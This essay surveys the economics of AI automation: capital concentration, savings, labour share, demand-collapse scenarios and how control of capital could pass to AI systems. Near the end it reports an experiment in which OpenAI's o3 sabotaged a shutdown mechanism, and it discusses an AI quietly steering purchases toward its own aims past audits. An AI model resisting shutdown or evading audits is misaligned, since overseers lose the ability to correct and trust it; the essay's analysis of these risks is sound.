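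Suppose one group starts with 10% of all capital. It earns a 10% annual return and saves 80% of that, so its capital grows by 8% a year. Everyone else earns 8% and saves 40%, so their capital grows by 3.2% a year. The table shows how long it takes the group to own half of all capital, assuming returns stay constant and all income comes from capital.

| What differs | Growth of the group's capital | Growth of everyone else's | Time until the group owns half |
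|---|---|---|---|
| Saving and returns | 8% | 3.2% | 48 years |
| Saving only (everyone earns 10%) | 8% | 4% | 58 years |
| Returns only (everyone saves 40%) | 4% | 3.2% | 285 years |
| Nothing | 4% | 4% | Never |

With these numbers, capital concentrates mainly because of the difference in saving. The higher return adds much less, partly because someone who spends most of her income also spends most of the extra return. The general level of returns also strongly affects how fast capital concentrates. If both returns were five times higher than assumed here, as they might be in an economy where robots build robots, the group would own half of all capital in under 12 years. If both were a tenth of the assumed level, it would take about 460 years.

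Everyone else's capital still grows in this example. By the time the group owns half, the others have about four and a half times what they started with. They have lost relative influence but become much richer, provided they had some capital to begin with. A quarter of Americans have none, so they gain nothing from the 3.2% growth.

Studies have found that saving rates rise all the way up the income distribution, so differences in saving can't be explained only by poor people needing their money for food and rent. Trammell and Patel's argument doesn't depend on today's rich continuing to save the most. If almost all income comes from investments, anyone who keeps saving more than other people, for whatever reason, will eventually be among the richest. Trammell suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some people will rationally save more because they never run out of things they want capital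 for, such as exploring the universe, while others just want a comfortable life. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend but would rather have it build data centres.

Imas replied that if people in general become satisfied with what machines can make, returns on capital will fall and rich people will have less reason to invest. That would slow the process a lot, judging by the 460-year figure, but wouldn't stop it unless the most eager savers also lost interest.

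Differences in saving can also come from obstacles rather than preferences. In a March 2026 draft, Bond and Kremens model frictions in saving that sort people into capitalists and workers.

### Investments closed to small savers

Higher returns for the rich come partly from investments that other people can't make. Much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand fast by taking customers from established ones. These firms are usually private during that time, so their shares don't trade on a stock exchange, and the gains go to founders, early employees and large private investors. Ordinary savers get a little of this growth indirectly, for example by owning shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

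According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. The usual explanation is that firms now depend more on technology and ideas than on equipment. Outsiders find it harder to value an unpublished algorithm than a fleet of lorries, and publishing the details might destroy the algorithm's value. Large investors can afford to investigate such a firm, so they will pay more for it than the public would. Extreme inequality would strengthen this trend, because a company has little reason to bear the costs of a stock-market listing if a few people own nearly all the money it could raise.

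The founders' share of the gains currently has an equalising effect, because it creates new fortunes that don't belong to the biggest investors of the past. If AI systems start and run companies instead, that source of turnover disappears, because the founders' share goes to the people who already own those systems.

AI might also help small savers by making private firms easier to value, or by making it cheaper to pool many small accounts into one large fund. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that if only large investors can buy into private firms, managing wealth could become a natural monopoly, a business in which the largest provider is always the cheapest. A public fund could then invest on behalf of people whose own savings are too small. The exclusion of small savers therefore depends at least as much on law and market design as on technology, and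 it is one of the easier conditions in the argument to change. But in the example above, giving everyone the same return only delayed the outcome from 48 years to 58.

### Heirs, trusts and risk

People without rich parents can currently build up capital by saving out of their wages. When they retire, their savings finance equipment that makes the next generation of workers more productive, which raises wages and lets younger people save too. If wages become a negligible part of income, this cycle stops. A child's wealth would then depend on how much her parents have, how many children they divide it among, and how much of it they pass on. Education, upbringing and talent would matter much less than they do now.

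A family that wasted its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect rich people to foresee this and protect their money from their descendants, for example with trusts that pay heirs an income but don't let them spend the capital quickly. Charitable foundations could also grow. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, which leaves little room for growth when they earn 6%, but they would still grow quickly if they earned 50%. If people also live much longer, heirs might wait most of their lives for an inheritance and then spend their last few decades many times richer than before.

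How people invest matters as well as how much they save. Imagine an investment that each year either doubles the money in it or loses 60%, with equal chances. On average it gains 20%. But somebody who puts in all her wealth each year will typically lose about 11% a year, since one good year and one bad year together turn $100 into $80. Somebody who puts in a third of her wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash will typically gain about 3% a year. One third is the share that gives the fastest long-run growth here, according to a formula called the Kelly rule.

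If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, the people who invest close to the Kelly rule will almost certainly own almost everything eventually. Trammell and Patel therefore expect nearly all wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save most, invest this way and can bind themselves and their heirs to continue. People who start with little would have to take much bigger risks to catch up, and most of them would go bust. This prediction concerns the very long run and assumes that property rights last that long.

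### Luck, automation and returns to wealth

Ownership can become more concentrated even if everyone is equally patient and earns the same return. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) model households that differ in skill and occasionally lose their whole fortune. This loss represents all the ways families lose wealth, including a death without a bequest. The richest households at any moment are mostly those that have gone longest without such a loss.

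Because fortunes keep disappearing, investors need a return above the rate at which they discount the future, or they won't accumulate enough capital. The gap is

r − ρ = p × σ × α

where r is the return on wealth, ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, p is the yearly rate at which fortunes disappear, σ measures how much people dislike having their consumption change over time, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. If p is 4% and σ is 1, a capital share of 30% produces a gap of 1.2 percentage points, and a share of 90% produces a gap of 3.6. Automation raises α and therefore r, so the fortunes that survive grow faster. Part of the gain from automation goes to owners in this way, which also makes wages more likely to stagnate or fall.

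In the simplest version of the model, α also equals a standard measure of inequality at the very top, which shows how much of any rich group's income goes to its richest members. When α is 0.3, the top tenth of the richest 1% receive about 20% of the 1%'s income, and when it is 0.9, they receive nearly 80%.

Moll and colleagues then tested how much of the recent rise in American income inequality their model could explain. The simple version puts the measure at only about 0.2, against roughly 0.7 in the data, so they added risky investments, which produce bigger fortunes. In this version, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 would have raised the measure from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75% of the increase that Piketty and two co-authors had estimated from American data. That rise means the top tenth of the richest 1% would have gone from receiving about 35% of that group's income to about 45%.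 Moll and colleagues also estimated that the return on investors' wealth has risen by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest on government bonds fell.

The 75% probably overstates automation's role. Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation so that it accounted for the whole fall in the labour share, though other things may have contributed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas mentioned research by an economist named Atkinson that finds no fall once the accounting rules are held constant. The rise in returns is better support for the mechanism, because Moll and colleagues estimated it separately.

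This model is less alarming than Trammell and Patel's forecast. In it, inequality rises to a new level and stays there, because new families keep replacing those that lose their money. Research does find substantial turnover among the very rich. The two accounts differ mainly over whether that turnover will continue, and perpetual trusts, AI investment managers and much longer lives are all reasons to expect less of it.

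### Does labour's share have to reach zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could make capital a much better substitute for labour and so raise capital's share of income. But he objects that a rise from 30% to 70% is very different from a rise to 100%. The latter requires the much stronger assumptions that people and machines are perfect substitutes and that capital grows without limit relative to the number of workers.

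He analyses the second possibility with supply and demand. The demand for capital depends on its marginal product, which usually falls as machines become more plentiful. The supply depends on the return savers require, which is perhaps 3 to 5% a year for waiting, plus enough to cover the machine's loss of value. Capital accumulates only as long as its return exceeds this requirement. It can grow without limit only if the return stays above the requirement no matter how much capital has accumulated.

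The earlier formula for output shows that the hurdle matters a great deal. With an elasticity of 2, a capital weight of one third, and a starting capital stock worth one year's output, the return before depreciation starts at 33% and falls towards 11% as capital accumulates, but never below it.

| Return needed to cover depreciation and waiting | Where accumulation stops | Labour share at that point |
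|---|---|---|
| 8% | Never | Falls towards zero |
| 15% | At about 33 times the starting capital | 26% |
| 20% | At about 6 times | 44% |
| 33% | Almost immediately | 66% |

The starting values are made up, but they show that easy substitution isn't enough to eliminate the labour share. Albrecht thinks the hurdle could be very high for AI. Owners lose money when next year's chips make this year's obsolete, and he considers a loss of 30% a year plausible for the most advanced hardware. Adding 3% to compensate owners for waiting brings the hurdle to 33%. So the rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for people would also make them expensive to own.

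The argument from obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because falling robot prices discourage investment at any given moment without stopping the number of machines from growing. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, loses 5% of its value to wear each year, and can be replaced by an equally good one for 25% less each year. If its owner also requires a 3% return for waiting, the robot needs to earn $33,000 in the first year. Ten years later, an equally good robot costs about $5,600 and needs to earn less than $1,900. That is still 33% of the price, but the lower amount makes it profitable to build far more robots. Scarce land, energy or materials, which Albrecht also mentions, could more plausibly stop that growth.

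His critique is about how income divides between labour and capital, and for simplicity he treats that division as inequality itself. It does not address the figures on who owns shares, the closed private markets, or the claim that persistent savers outgrow everyone else. If some people will save for a 3% return and others only for 5%, the first group keeps buying capital after the second stops, and can end up with most of it even if the total no longer grows. The labour share would still limit how unequal incomes became. If 1% of people owned all the capital and everyone earned the same wage, a capital share of 70% would mean a Gini coefficient of about 0.69, which is exceptionally unequal for a country, but most people would still be living on their pay. A capital share of 100% would mean a Gini coefficient of 0.99 and leave them with no income of their own.

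Albrecht also disagrees with Moll and colleagues about how savers behave. Albrecht's benchmark assumes that people will supply any amount of capital at one fixed return, so automation can't permanently raise what owners earn. Moll and colleagues assume that people supply more capital only at a higher return, so automation can enrich owners permanently. They call this the less extreme assumption, and the rise in returns since 1980 is some evidence for it.

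### Countries without much capital

For the past 75 years or so, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. Poor countries had many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and methods could raise output quickly. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Stiglitz, argue that full automation would end this advantage.

Suppose two countries have the same technology, but one has 20 times as much capital per person. Under the standard assumption that capital needs workers and earns a third of income, average income in the richer country is only about 2.7 times as high. An extra machine earns more than seven times as much in the poorer country, so investors have a strong reason to put it there. If machines need no workers, an extra machine earns about the same in either country. The richer country then has 20 times the income, and investors can't get a higher return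 by moving capital to the poorer one.

Countries with valuable natural resources might do better. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil, not the workforce. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so the poorest countries would receive only that share even if they owned all of them. Foreigners also own many of the resources in developing countries, including around half of South Africa's. The 5% could rise a great deal if robots eventually made land and energy scarce. Trammell and Patel expect that to happen, though perhaps not for a long time, and the gains would go to the owners of those resources, wherever they lived.

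### When money can buy talent

People without capital have sometimes outcompeted people with a lot of it by being more skilled. L Rudolf L (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI would prevent this.

He observes that the best people are surprisingly hard to buy with money. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later with much less money and has far surpassed it. A century earlier, the Wright brothers, with only the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. Investors often can't recognise talent unless they have some themselves, there is little of it to hire, and the most gifted people tend to care about things other than pay.

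AI systems can be copied, so once one proves to be a brilliant researcher, anyone who can pay for the computing power can have a thousand copies working on whatever they want. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for a single founder. L Rudolf L concedes that AI currently makes it easier to start a business, and he expects politics to stay open to newcomers for longer than science or commerce, since voters will probably want human politicians. But he thinks people's position would eventually depend on what they or their families owned before AI replaced human labour, and social mobility would end.

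His examples show that talent can beat money, but he picked them knowing who had won, so they don't show how often it happens. Rich people may still usually get their way. Even so, AI differs from human labour in that it can be copied, and this weakens the main advantage a poor but gifted person has.

The ranking of the rich might still change. If every wealthy investor can hire the same researchers, research no longer gives any of them an edge, and profits move to whatever is still scarce, perhaps energy, building permits or suitable land. The owners of those things may not be the richest people today. Trammell and Patel also forecast that patient investors would gradually overtake impatient ones. However, both changes would occur among people who already have capital, and neither would help anyone else acquire it.

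L Rudolf L does not think this would have to make anyone poor. He calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled about 16 times, giving 1% of it to people abroad would come to $500,000 for every person on Earth, and an explosively growing economy might get there quickly. The recipients would be comfortable, but they would depend on gifts they had no means of demanding. He doubts governments would do much to spread ownership instead, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that traces every large past reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic.

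## Whether production can go on without human customers and savers

A common objection to these scenarios is that firms can't replace their workers without losing their customers. People who lose their wages buy less, so automated factories would soon have nobody to sell to. If so, people would keep some leverage even after machines could do their jobs, because firms would still need them as customers.

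Firms need households to spend, which provides revenue, and to save, which provides the money to build new factories and data centres. If households spend too little, existing machines sit idle, and if they save too little, nobody can pay for new ones.

### A collapse in demand

The best-known account of the spending problem is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), also called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The small investment research firm published it on 22 February 2026 as a memo to investors dated June 2028, and describes it as a scenario, not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested it partly caused a fall in share prices that week.

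| Date in the scenario | Events |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Companies start replacing office workers with AI; profits and share prices rise |
| October 2026 | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, peaks near 8,000 |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The United States is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000; software companies default on their loans |
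| November 2027 | Markets crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak |

The process begins with software companies that charge clients per user. When clients lay off 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. The software company then cuts its own staff and spends some of the savings on AI, which allows more cuts. Other industries do the same. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up making $45,000 driving for Uber, and people like her push down the pay of existing drivers. Office workers hold half of all jobs in the scenario and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, so shops and restaurants lose business too. Companies that sell to consumers respond to weak sales by automating more.

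In CitriniResearch's scenario, each company acts sensibly, but nothing naturally slows the process as a whole. The labour share falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% by 2028 in the scenario. The essay uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

### Where the lost wages go

In one of CitriniResearch's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. The staff lose $30 million a year. Half of that goes to the company's AI suppliers and the other half to its owners, or to its customers if competition forces it to cut prices. The essay describes how the staff stop spending, but contains much less about what the suppliers, owners and customers do with the $30 million.

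Two days later, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), from the large trading firm Citadel Securities, made a similar point about the whole economy. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports, so if output is booming, at least one of these must be rising. Ghost GDP therefore doesn't work as accounting, because goods that nobody buys pile up in warehouses and firms soon stop making them. But this argument only rules out output booming while demand collapses. Both can still fall together, as they do in the scenario from 2027 onward.

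How likely that is depends on what owners do with their extra income. In the scenario, 10% of GDP moves from wages to capital. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and owners spend 40, consumption falls by 5% of GDP. Citadel Securities puts investment in AI in early 2026 at about $650 billion a year, or 2% of GDP, so it would have to rise to about 7% to make up for that fall alone. In CitriniResearch's scenario, the biggest builders of data centres spend $150 to 200 billion a quarter, or $600 to 800 billion a year, which is about the same as in 2026. The scenario therefore works only if owners hold on to a lot of money without spending it or building much with it.

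The scenario also depends on the government doing very little. CitriniResearch notes that the United States accepted deficits of 15% during the COVID-19 pandemic, three times the gap in this example, but in its scenario politicians argue while the economy declines. Citadel Securities expects democracies to respond with taxes, spending and regulation. It also expects that very rapid automation would raise the price of computing power until people were again cheaper for some tasks. That would slow the layoffs, though probably only until firms could build more data centres.

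Falling prices would help people too, but not much with their debts. The former product manager would need prices to drop by 75% to be as well off as before, and her mortgage payments wouldn't drop at all. CitriniResearch's argument is stronger on this point, since American households owe about $13 trillion on mortgages that lenders granted assuming borrowers would keep their incomes.

The fall in share prices is harder to explain. Shares are claims on profits, and as labour's portion of income falls from 56% to 46%, capital's rises from 44% to 54%. Even with no growth in output, capital's income would rise by 23%. Interest rates also fall in the scenario, which normally makes the same profits more valuable to investors. Shares could still lose 38% if the gains went to companies outside the stock market, or if a banking panic made investors desperate for cash. They could also fall if competition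 forced companies to pass their savings on to customers, as happens to delivery apps in the essay, but then customers would have more money to spend on other things.

CitriniResearch's story is therefore more convincing as a recession that policy fails to stop than as a permanent spiral. Citadel Securities goes too far the other way when it says a sustained collapse would require, among other things, near-total replacement of labour and no response from governments. An ordinary recession requires only that spending fall faster than governments and central banks react.

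Workers can take little comfort from these replies to CitriniResearch. Owners buying yachts and firms buying chips can sustain demand while the people who used to earn the money still have no jobs. The less the economy depends on those people's spending, the less leverage they have as customers.

### Why firms might automate too much

Firms might also foresee the loss of customers and limit their automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition would prevent this restraint. In its model, several identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how many of its jobs to give to AI. Workers spend part of their pay on the product. A firm that lays people off keeps all the savings on wages, but the lost sales are spread across every firm in the industry.

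Suppose an industry has seven firms, a worker costs $60,000 a year, and AI can do her job for $18,000. Replacing her saves her employer $42,000. She spent half her pay on the industry's products. New work or benefits replace 30% of her lost income, so the industry loses $21,000 in sales. Her employer bears only a seventh of that loss, or $3,000. The employer must also pay to fit AI into the business, and this cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $60,000 for the hardest.

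A firm acting alone replaces workers until this integration cost reaches $39,000, the wage saving minus its own lost sales, by which point it has replaced 65% of its staff. If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the full $21,000 of lost sales and stop at 35%. Both owners and workers would be better off with fewer layoffs. Compared with no automation, each firm gains $975 a year per original job when the firms act separately and $3,675 when they act together.

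An agreement to automate less wouldn't last, because each firm does better by replacing 65% of its staff whatever the others do. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of them and stop at 35%. If integration cost nothing and each layoff cost the industry more in sales than it saved in wages, firms with enough competitors would automate every job and end up poorer than when they started. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that other firms lose, $18,000 in this example. A universal basic income would support people's spending but, in their model, wouldn't change any firm's decision about the next layoff.

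The result depends heavily on what happens to the money that workers no longer receive. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who do. By their formula, firms in the example would replace 61% of staff if owners spent half their profits in the industry, and 48% if they spent nine tenths. The excess disappears only if owners spend all their profits there.

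It's quite plausible that very little comes back to a single industry, such as restaurants in a city full of office workers. This is less plausible for a whole economy, because profits that owners spend or invest anywhere become other firms' revenue. The $18,000 that firms pay for AI also becomes income for chipmakers and power companies, but the model treats it as lost to the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a model with several industries to show a bigger problem, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all the others. They don't weigh this against the sales that owners and AI suppliers would create.

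They suggest looking for falling profits in industries with many competitors and mass layoffs, which is a good test because automation that only cut costs should raise profits. They say layoffs haven't yet been large or fast enough for the effect to show, and present their work as identifying a weakness in the economy, not a crisis already under way.

### Machines selling to machines

If owners and firms can replace workers as customers, production might eventually need hardly any human customers. In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an AI system. An automated investment fund buys the company. The company stops selling batteries for family cars and instead makes them for lorries that carry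 raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on building mines, roads and factories that weren't for anyone.

Alexander reduces the idea to two companies. One makes mining robots from steel and takes steel as payment. The other uses mining robots to produce steel and takes robots as payment. The two could keep trading and growing forever, even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

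For this to work physically, the machines have to produce more than they use up. Suppose a robot produces 10 tonnes of steel in its working life, and building a new one takes 8 tonnes, including its share of the mines and factories. Eight robots then produce enough steel for ten, so each generation is 25% larger than the last. If a new robot took 12 tonnes, the circuit would shrink and eventually stop. A real circuit would also need chips, energy, transport and repairs. Any of these that still needed people would be a bottleneck of the kind Restrepo describes, so the circuit can run on its own only when nearly all the work of making more machines is automated.

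Somebody also has to keep reinvesting the output in more machines. Alexander doubts anyone would do this on purpose. The first companies sold to people, later ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of suppliers should lead back to a human customer. Chains of investors should likewise lead back to human shareholders, though he isn't sure about this. Nobody would pay to set up a loop of companies that served no human, so it would have to arise by accident. That could happen if a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and the nearest human customer, each serving the next slightly badly.

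But an owner could finance such a circuit without making a mistake. The most persistent savers Trammell and Patel describe would keep reinvesting because they wanted more capital, perhaps to explore space, and a government might reinvest to build a bigger army. Such an economy would still have human owners, unless AI systems came to hold the proceeds themselves. The national accounts would still balance because investment can take the place of consumption, so the accounting that counts against CitriniResearch's crash is consistent with an economy that has very few human customers.

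People could still live well in an economy like this. If human consumption fell from about 70% of American output to 10% while output grew sevenfold, people would consume as much as before, and further growth would let them consume more. Alexander imagines companies fetching water from glaciers on Pluto for shareholders who can't think of anything better to buy. People's consumption would depend on owning shares or receiving some from a government or charity, and those without any would have nothing to trade for what the machines produced.

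Alexander calls all this speculation, and he expects superintelligent AI to change the world before anyone could build an economy around it. His example of two companies shows that production without human customers is coherent, but not that owners would choose it. Coherence is still enough to answer the objection that production is impossible without human customers.

### When automation runs short of savings

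Somebody has to pay for the machines before they earn anything. That money comes from what people or firms save, and part of those savings comes from wages. Automation could therefore undermine itself by reducing the wages that help finance it.

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) shows how automation could leave each generation worse off than the one before. In its model, machines replace young unskilled workers but make older skilled workers more productive. The young earn less, so they save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation starts work in an economy with less equipment and fewer skilled people, which lowers wages again. The decline eventually levels off, and suitable transfers between generations could make everyone better off. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues) similarly finds that, under certain conditions, smart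 machines can reduce demand over time by undermining their own customer base.

These results depend on who saves. Take an economy with output of 100, where wages fall from 60 to 45 and other income rises from 40 to 55. If workers save 10% of their pay and owners save 5% of their income, total saving falls from 8 to 7.25. If owners instead save 40%, total saving rises from 22 to 26.5. Sachs and Kotlikoff's fear is reasonable if the owners are mostly retired people living off their investments. But if they are rich people who save much of their income, as studies of saving suggest, a shift from wages to capital should leave more money to invest in machines.

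In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots make people poorer in the long run, while large ones make them better off.

### Automation breakaway

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation no longer needs workers' savings. Their economy produces output from ordinary capital and from a mixture of human and artificial labour:

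Y = K^α × M^(1−α)

M = [(1−b) × h × L^r + b × A^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is ordinary capital and α is the share of output that its owners receive. M is the mix of human labour L and artificial labour A. Machines do a share b of the tasks, and h measures how much AI helps people with the rest. The elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is 1/(1−r), which is always above 1 here.

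People do the work that A can't, and they earn wages for it. The owners of K and A receive everything else and can use it to buy more of both. Automation breakaway happens when

(saving from capital income) + (saving from artificial-labour income) ≥ required investment

Required investment is the minimum owners must spend to replace worn-out capital and keep automating new tasks at a given pace. In the table, required investment is set at 20 and owners' saving at 40% of their income.

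| | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Owners' saving | Breakaway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 16 | No |
| Wages fall a little | 100 | 52 | 48 | 19.2 | No |
| Wages fall further | 100 | 45 | 55 | 22 | Yes |
| Output and wages both grow | 130 | 78 | 52 | 20.8 | Yes |
| Output falls, and wages fall more | 95 | 43 | 52 | 20.8 | Yes |

At the start, owners are 4 short of what they need to fund automation. Workers who save 10% of their wages provide 6, which covers the gap. If all workers refused to lend, owners would have to save more or automate more slowly, so workers have some leverage as savers. Once wages have fallen to 45, owners have 2 to spare, and workers could no longer hold automation back by refusing to lend. They could probably still earn a return on their savings, because extra machines would still be useful, but they could no longer use those savings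 to bargain.

Wages can fall without breakaway, as in the second row, and breakaway can happen while wages are rising, as in the fourth. It can also happen while the economy shrinks, if enough income moves from workers to owners. The fourth row is favourable to breakaway, since a bigger economy usually has more machines to replace. If required investment stayed at a fifth of output, growth alone wouldn't cause breakaway, which would come only when the labour share fell to 50%.

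In Edhan and Hellman's model, when owners add artificial labour and everything else stays the same, the saving available from owners' income always increases. Wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is above 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share of output. If that share is a third, the threshold is 3, so extra artificial labour raises wages at an elasticity of 2 and lowers them at 4. Rising wages would therefore not show that automation still depends on workers' savings.

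The number of jobs is a poor guide too. Suppose each job consists of 10 essential tasks and disappears only when machines can do all of them. If the tasks machines can do are spread randomly across jobs, 65% of jobs still need a person when machines can do 90% of tasks, but fewer than 10% do when machines can do 99%. In this model, total wages can shrink towards zero while pay in the few remaining jobs rises. How much workers can save depends only on total wages, so a few very well-paid workers wouldn't necessarily preserve savers' leverage.

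An economy can also pass breakaway and then fall back. In one version of the model, each further task costs more to automate than the last, and automating another 1% of all tasks costs five times as much when machines already do 90% of them as when they do 50%. Owners' saving has to keep up with that cost, or they have to automate more slowly. Breakaway could well come before full automation and then fail during the last, most expensive part.

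Investors may stop relying on workers' savings earlier than they need to. Edhan and Hellman assume that raising money from workers costs more than using profits, for example because of bank fees and contracts, and that changing sources of finance quickly adds expense. If investors expect wages to shrink, they can therefore gain by starting to switch while workers' savings are still useful. Savers could then lose leverage before a breakaway is visible in the data.

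The model does not estimate how close any real economy is to this point. It also assumes that firms sell everything they make. In a slump like the one CitriniResearch describes, firms could run short of customers, and profits could fall along with wages. Owners would then have less to invest, which could delay breakaway and keep automation dependent on savers for longer.

Ordinary people's money can still matter after breakaway. Edhan and Hellman classify savings by the kind of income they come from, whoever receives it, so dividends that a pension fund reinvests for a nurse count as saving from capital. If pension funds owned most of the machines, an economy could be well past breakaway and still get most of its finance from ordinary people. They would lose their leverage as savers only if other people owned the capital, or if they had no say in what their pension funds did with it.

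## How capital could pass from people to AI systems

A nurse could lose all influence over her pension fund while keeping her full stake in it, if an AI system made the fund's decisions and the trustees couldn't judge them. Legal title could pass to AI systems later if legislators allowed them to own property. Both changes could happen without theft, since owners might hand over control to earn more, and legislators might grant property rights because they expect this to make AI systems safer or easier to govern.

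### How owners give up control

Kulveit and colleagues begin with how people steer the economy today. People sometimes do so deliberately, by striking, boycotting a company, refusing to work in an industry they dislike or giving money to a cause. But mostly they do it without meaning to. For example, a cup of coffee reaches a customer because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living and because the customer has wages to spend. People make most economic decisions, although software already makes a few in trading, logistics and product recommendation.

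Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to take over many more business decisions, including whom firms hire, what they invest in and which suppliers they use. One reason is that a firm whose managers must approve every decision will lose business to competitors whose AI systems decide better and faster, possibly until it can't compete at all. Investors will also favour firms that rely on AI systems, because AI systems can be copied faster than people can be trained. Regulation favours AI too, because firms that employ people must pay social security contributions and obey minimum-wage and safety laws, and few such rules apply to AI. If students think AI will soon manage investments, few will spend years learning to do it, and firms will stop training them. The change will then come sooner, and fewer people will be able to take the work back.

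Suppose a retailer's AI system makes 10,000 purchases a day, and one in a thousand is a mistake that costs $2,000. Paying a person to check a purchase costs $5. Checking them all would cost $50,000 a day and save at most $20,000, so the retailer has good reason to stop checking every purchase. But checking a random 2% would cost $1,000 a day and let the retailer estimate within a few months how often the system makes mistakes.

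Competition therefore gives owners a reason to stop approving each decision, but not to stop auditing decisions, setting budgets or replacing a system that performs badly. The argument that owners will lose control is stronger where an audit can't find the problem. A system could, for example, slowly shift business to suppliers that served its own aims while making each purchase look reasonable.

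Owners also need to be able to switch the system off. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers asked it to let "the machine", rather than itself, be shut down. These were staged tests of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so they show that the behaviour can occur but not how often a company would encounter it.

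Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in either relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, AI systems' own operations might eventually take up nearly all economic activity, for example in vast computing facilities running calculations that no person understands or needs, even while people prospered from shares, welfare payments or a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards what they value.

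Absolute disempowerment could happen even if AI systems didn't outbid people for land and energy, because markets could stop maintaining the supply chains and infrastructure that people depend on. A railway that earned nearly all its money carrying parts between automated plants might close its passenger stations. Virtual entertainment, mood-altering drugs and some other things would still be cheap. Financial markets might move too fast for people to take part in, and the economy might become too complex for them to regulate. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live off systems they neither understand nor influence.

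The relative outcome requires little more than continued delegation, but the absolute outcome also requires people to become poor, because firms have no reason to abandon customers who can pay. People who held title to valuable shares and received the dividends would still be able to pay, so it matters a great deal whether people keep title after control has passed to AI systems.

### What the law allows now

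AI systems are currently property themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI company can switch off or reprogram its systems as it likes. If it promised one of them a share of its earnings, it could break the promise at will.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) explains that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can't own assets, enter a binding agreement or receive payment directly, because a person always holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. When an agent books a flight, it spends money that belongs to a person or a company, even if they know little about the booking.

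The obvious way for an AI system to hold capital without being a legal person is through a company, which the law already treats as a person that can own things. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires directors to be human, but a director who approved whatever an AI system proposed would satisfy that rule on paper. The rules for other kinds of organisation are looser. According to Arbel and colleagues, many states don't require limited liability companies to disclose their owners, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that govern themselves through an algorithm. The legal scholars Lynn LoPucki and Shawn Bayern have argued that autonomous software can operate through legal entities like these. Xu replies, in effect, that a company or trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. These positions are compatible, since the software could make all the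 decisions while people remained the legal owners.

Software can generate the pair of keys that a cryptocurrency wallet needs, without a bank or an identity document, and anyone with the private key can move the money. If only an AI agent held that key, it would have complete practical control of the money but no legal title to it. Xu proposes an economy built this way, in which agents earn cryptocurrency and use it to buy their own computing power and electricity. Programs called smart contracts would hold each payment until the work was done, so agents wouldn't need courts.

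But a key can protect only digital money. Whoever owns the servers an agent runs on can unplug them, and might also be able to read the key, which is why Xu wants agents to run on hardware that hides it. To hold a data centre or a farm securely, an AI system would still need a person or company to be the property's legal owner.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to create a type of company that AI systems would run, which would also make those systems easier to govern. This "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. People would own it and have to register as its owners. Whoever set one up would give an AI manager a private key, and nobody could act for the company without a valid key. The manager could issue more limited keys to other systems. For example, an assistant that made seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet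 connection might let one copy look at the network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank would only need to check the key, and investigators could trace each action back to a human owner.

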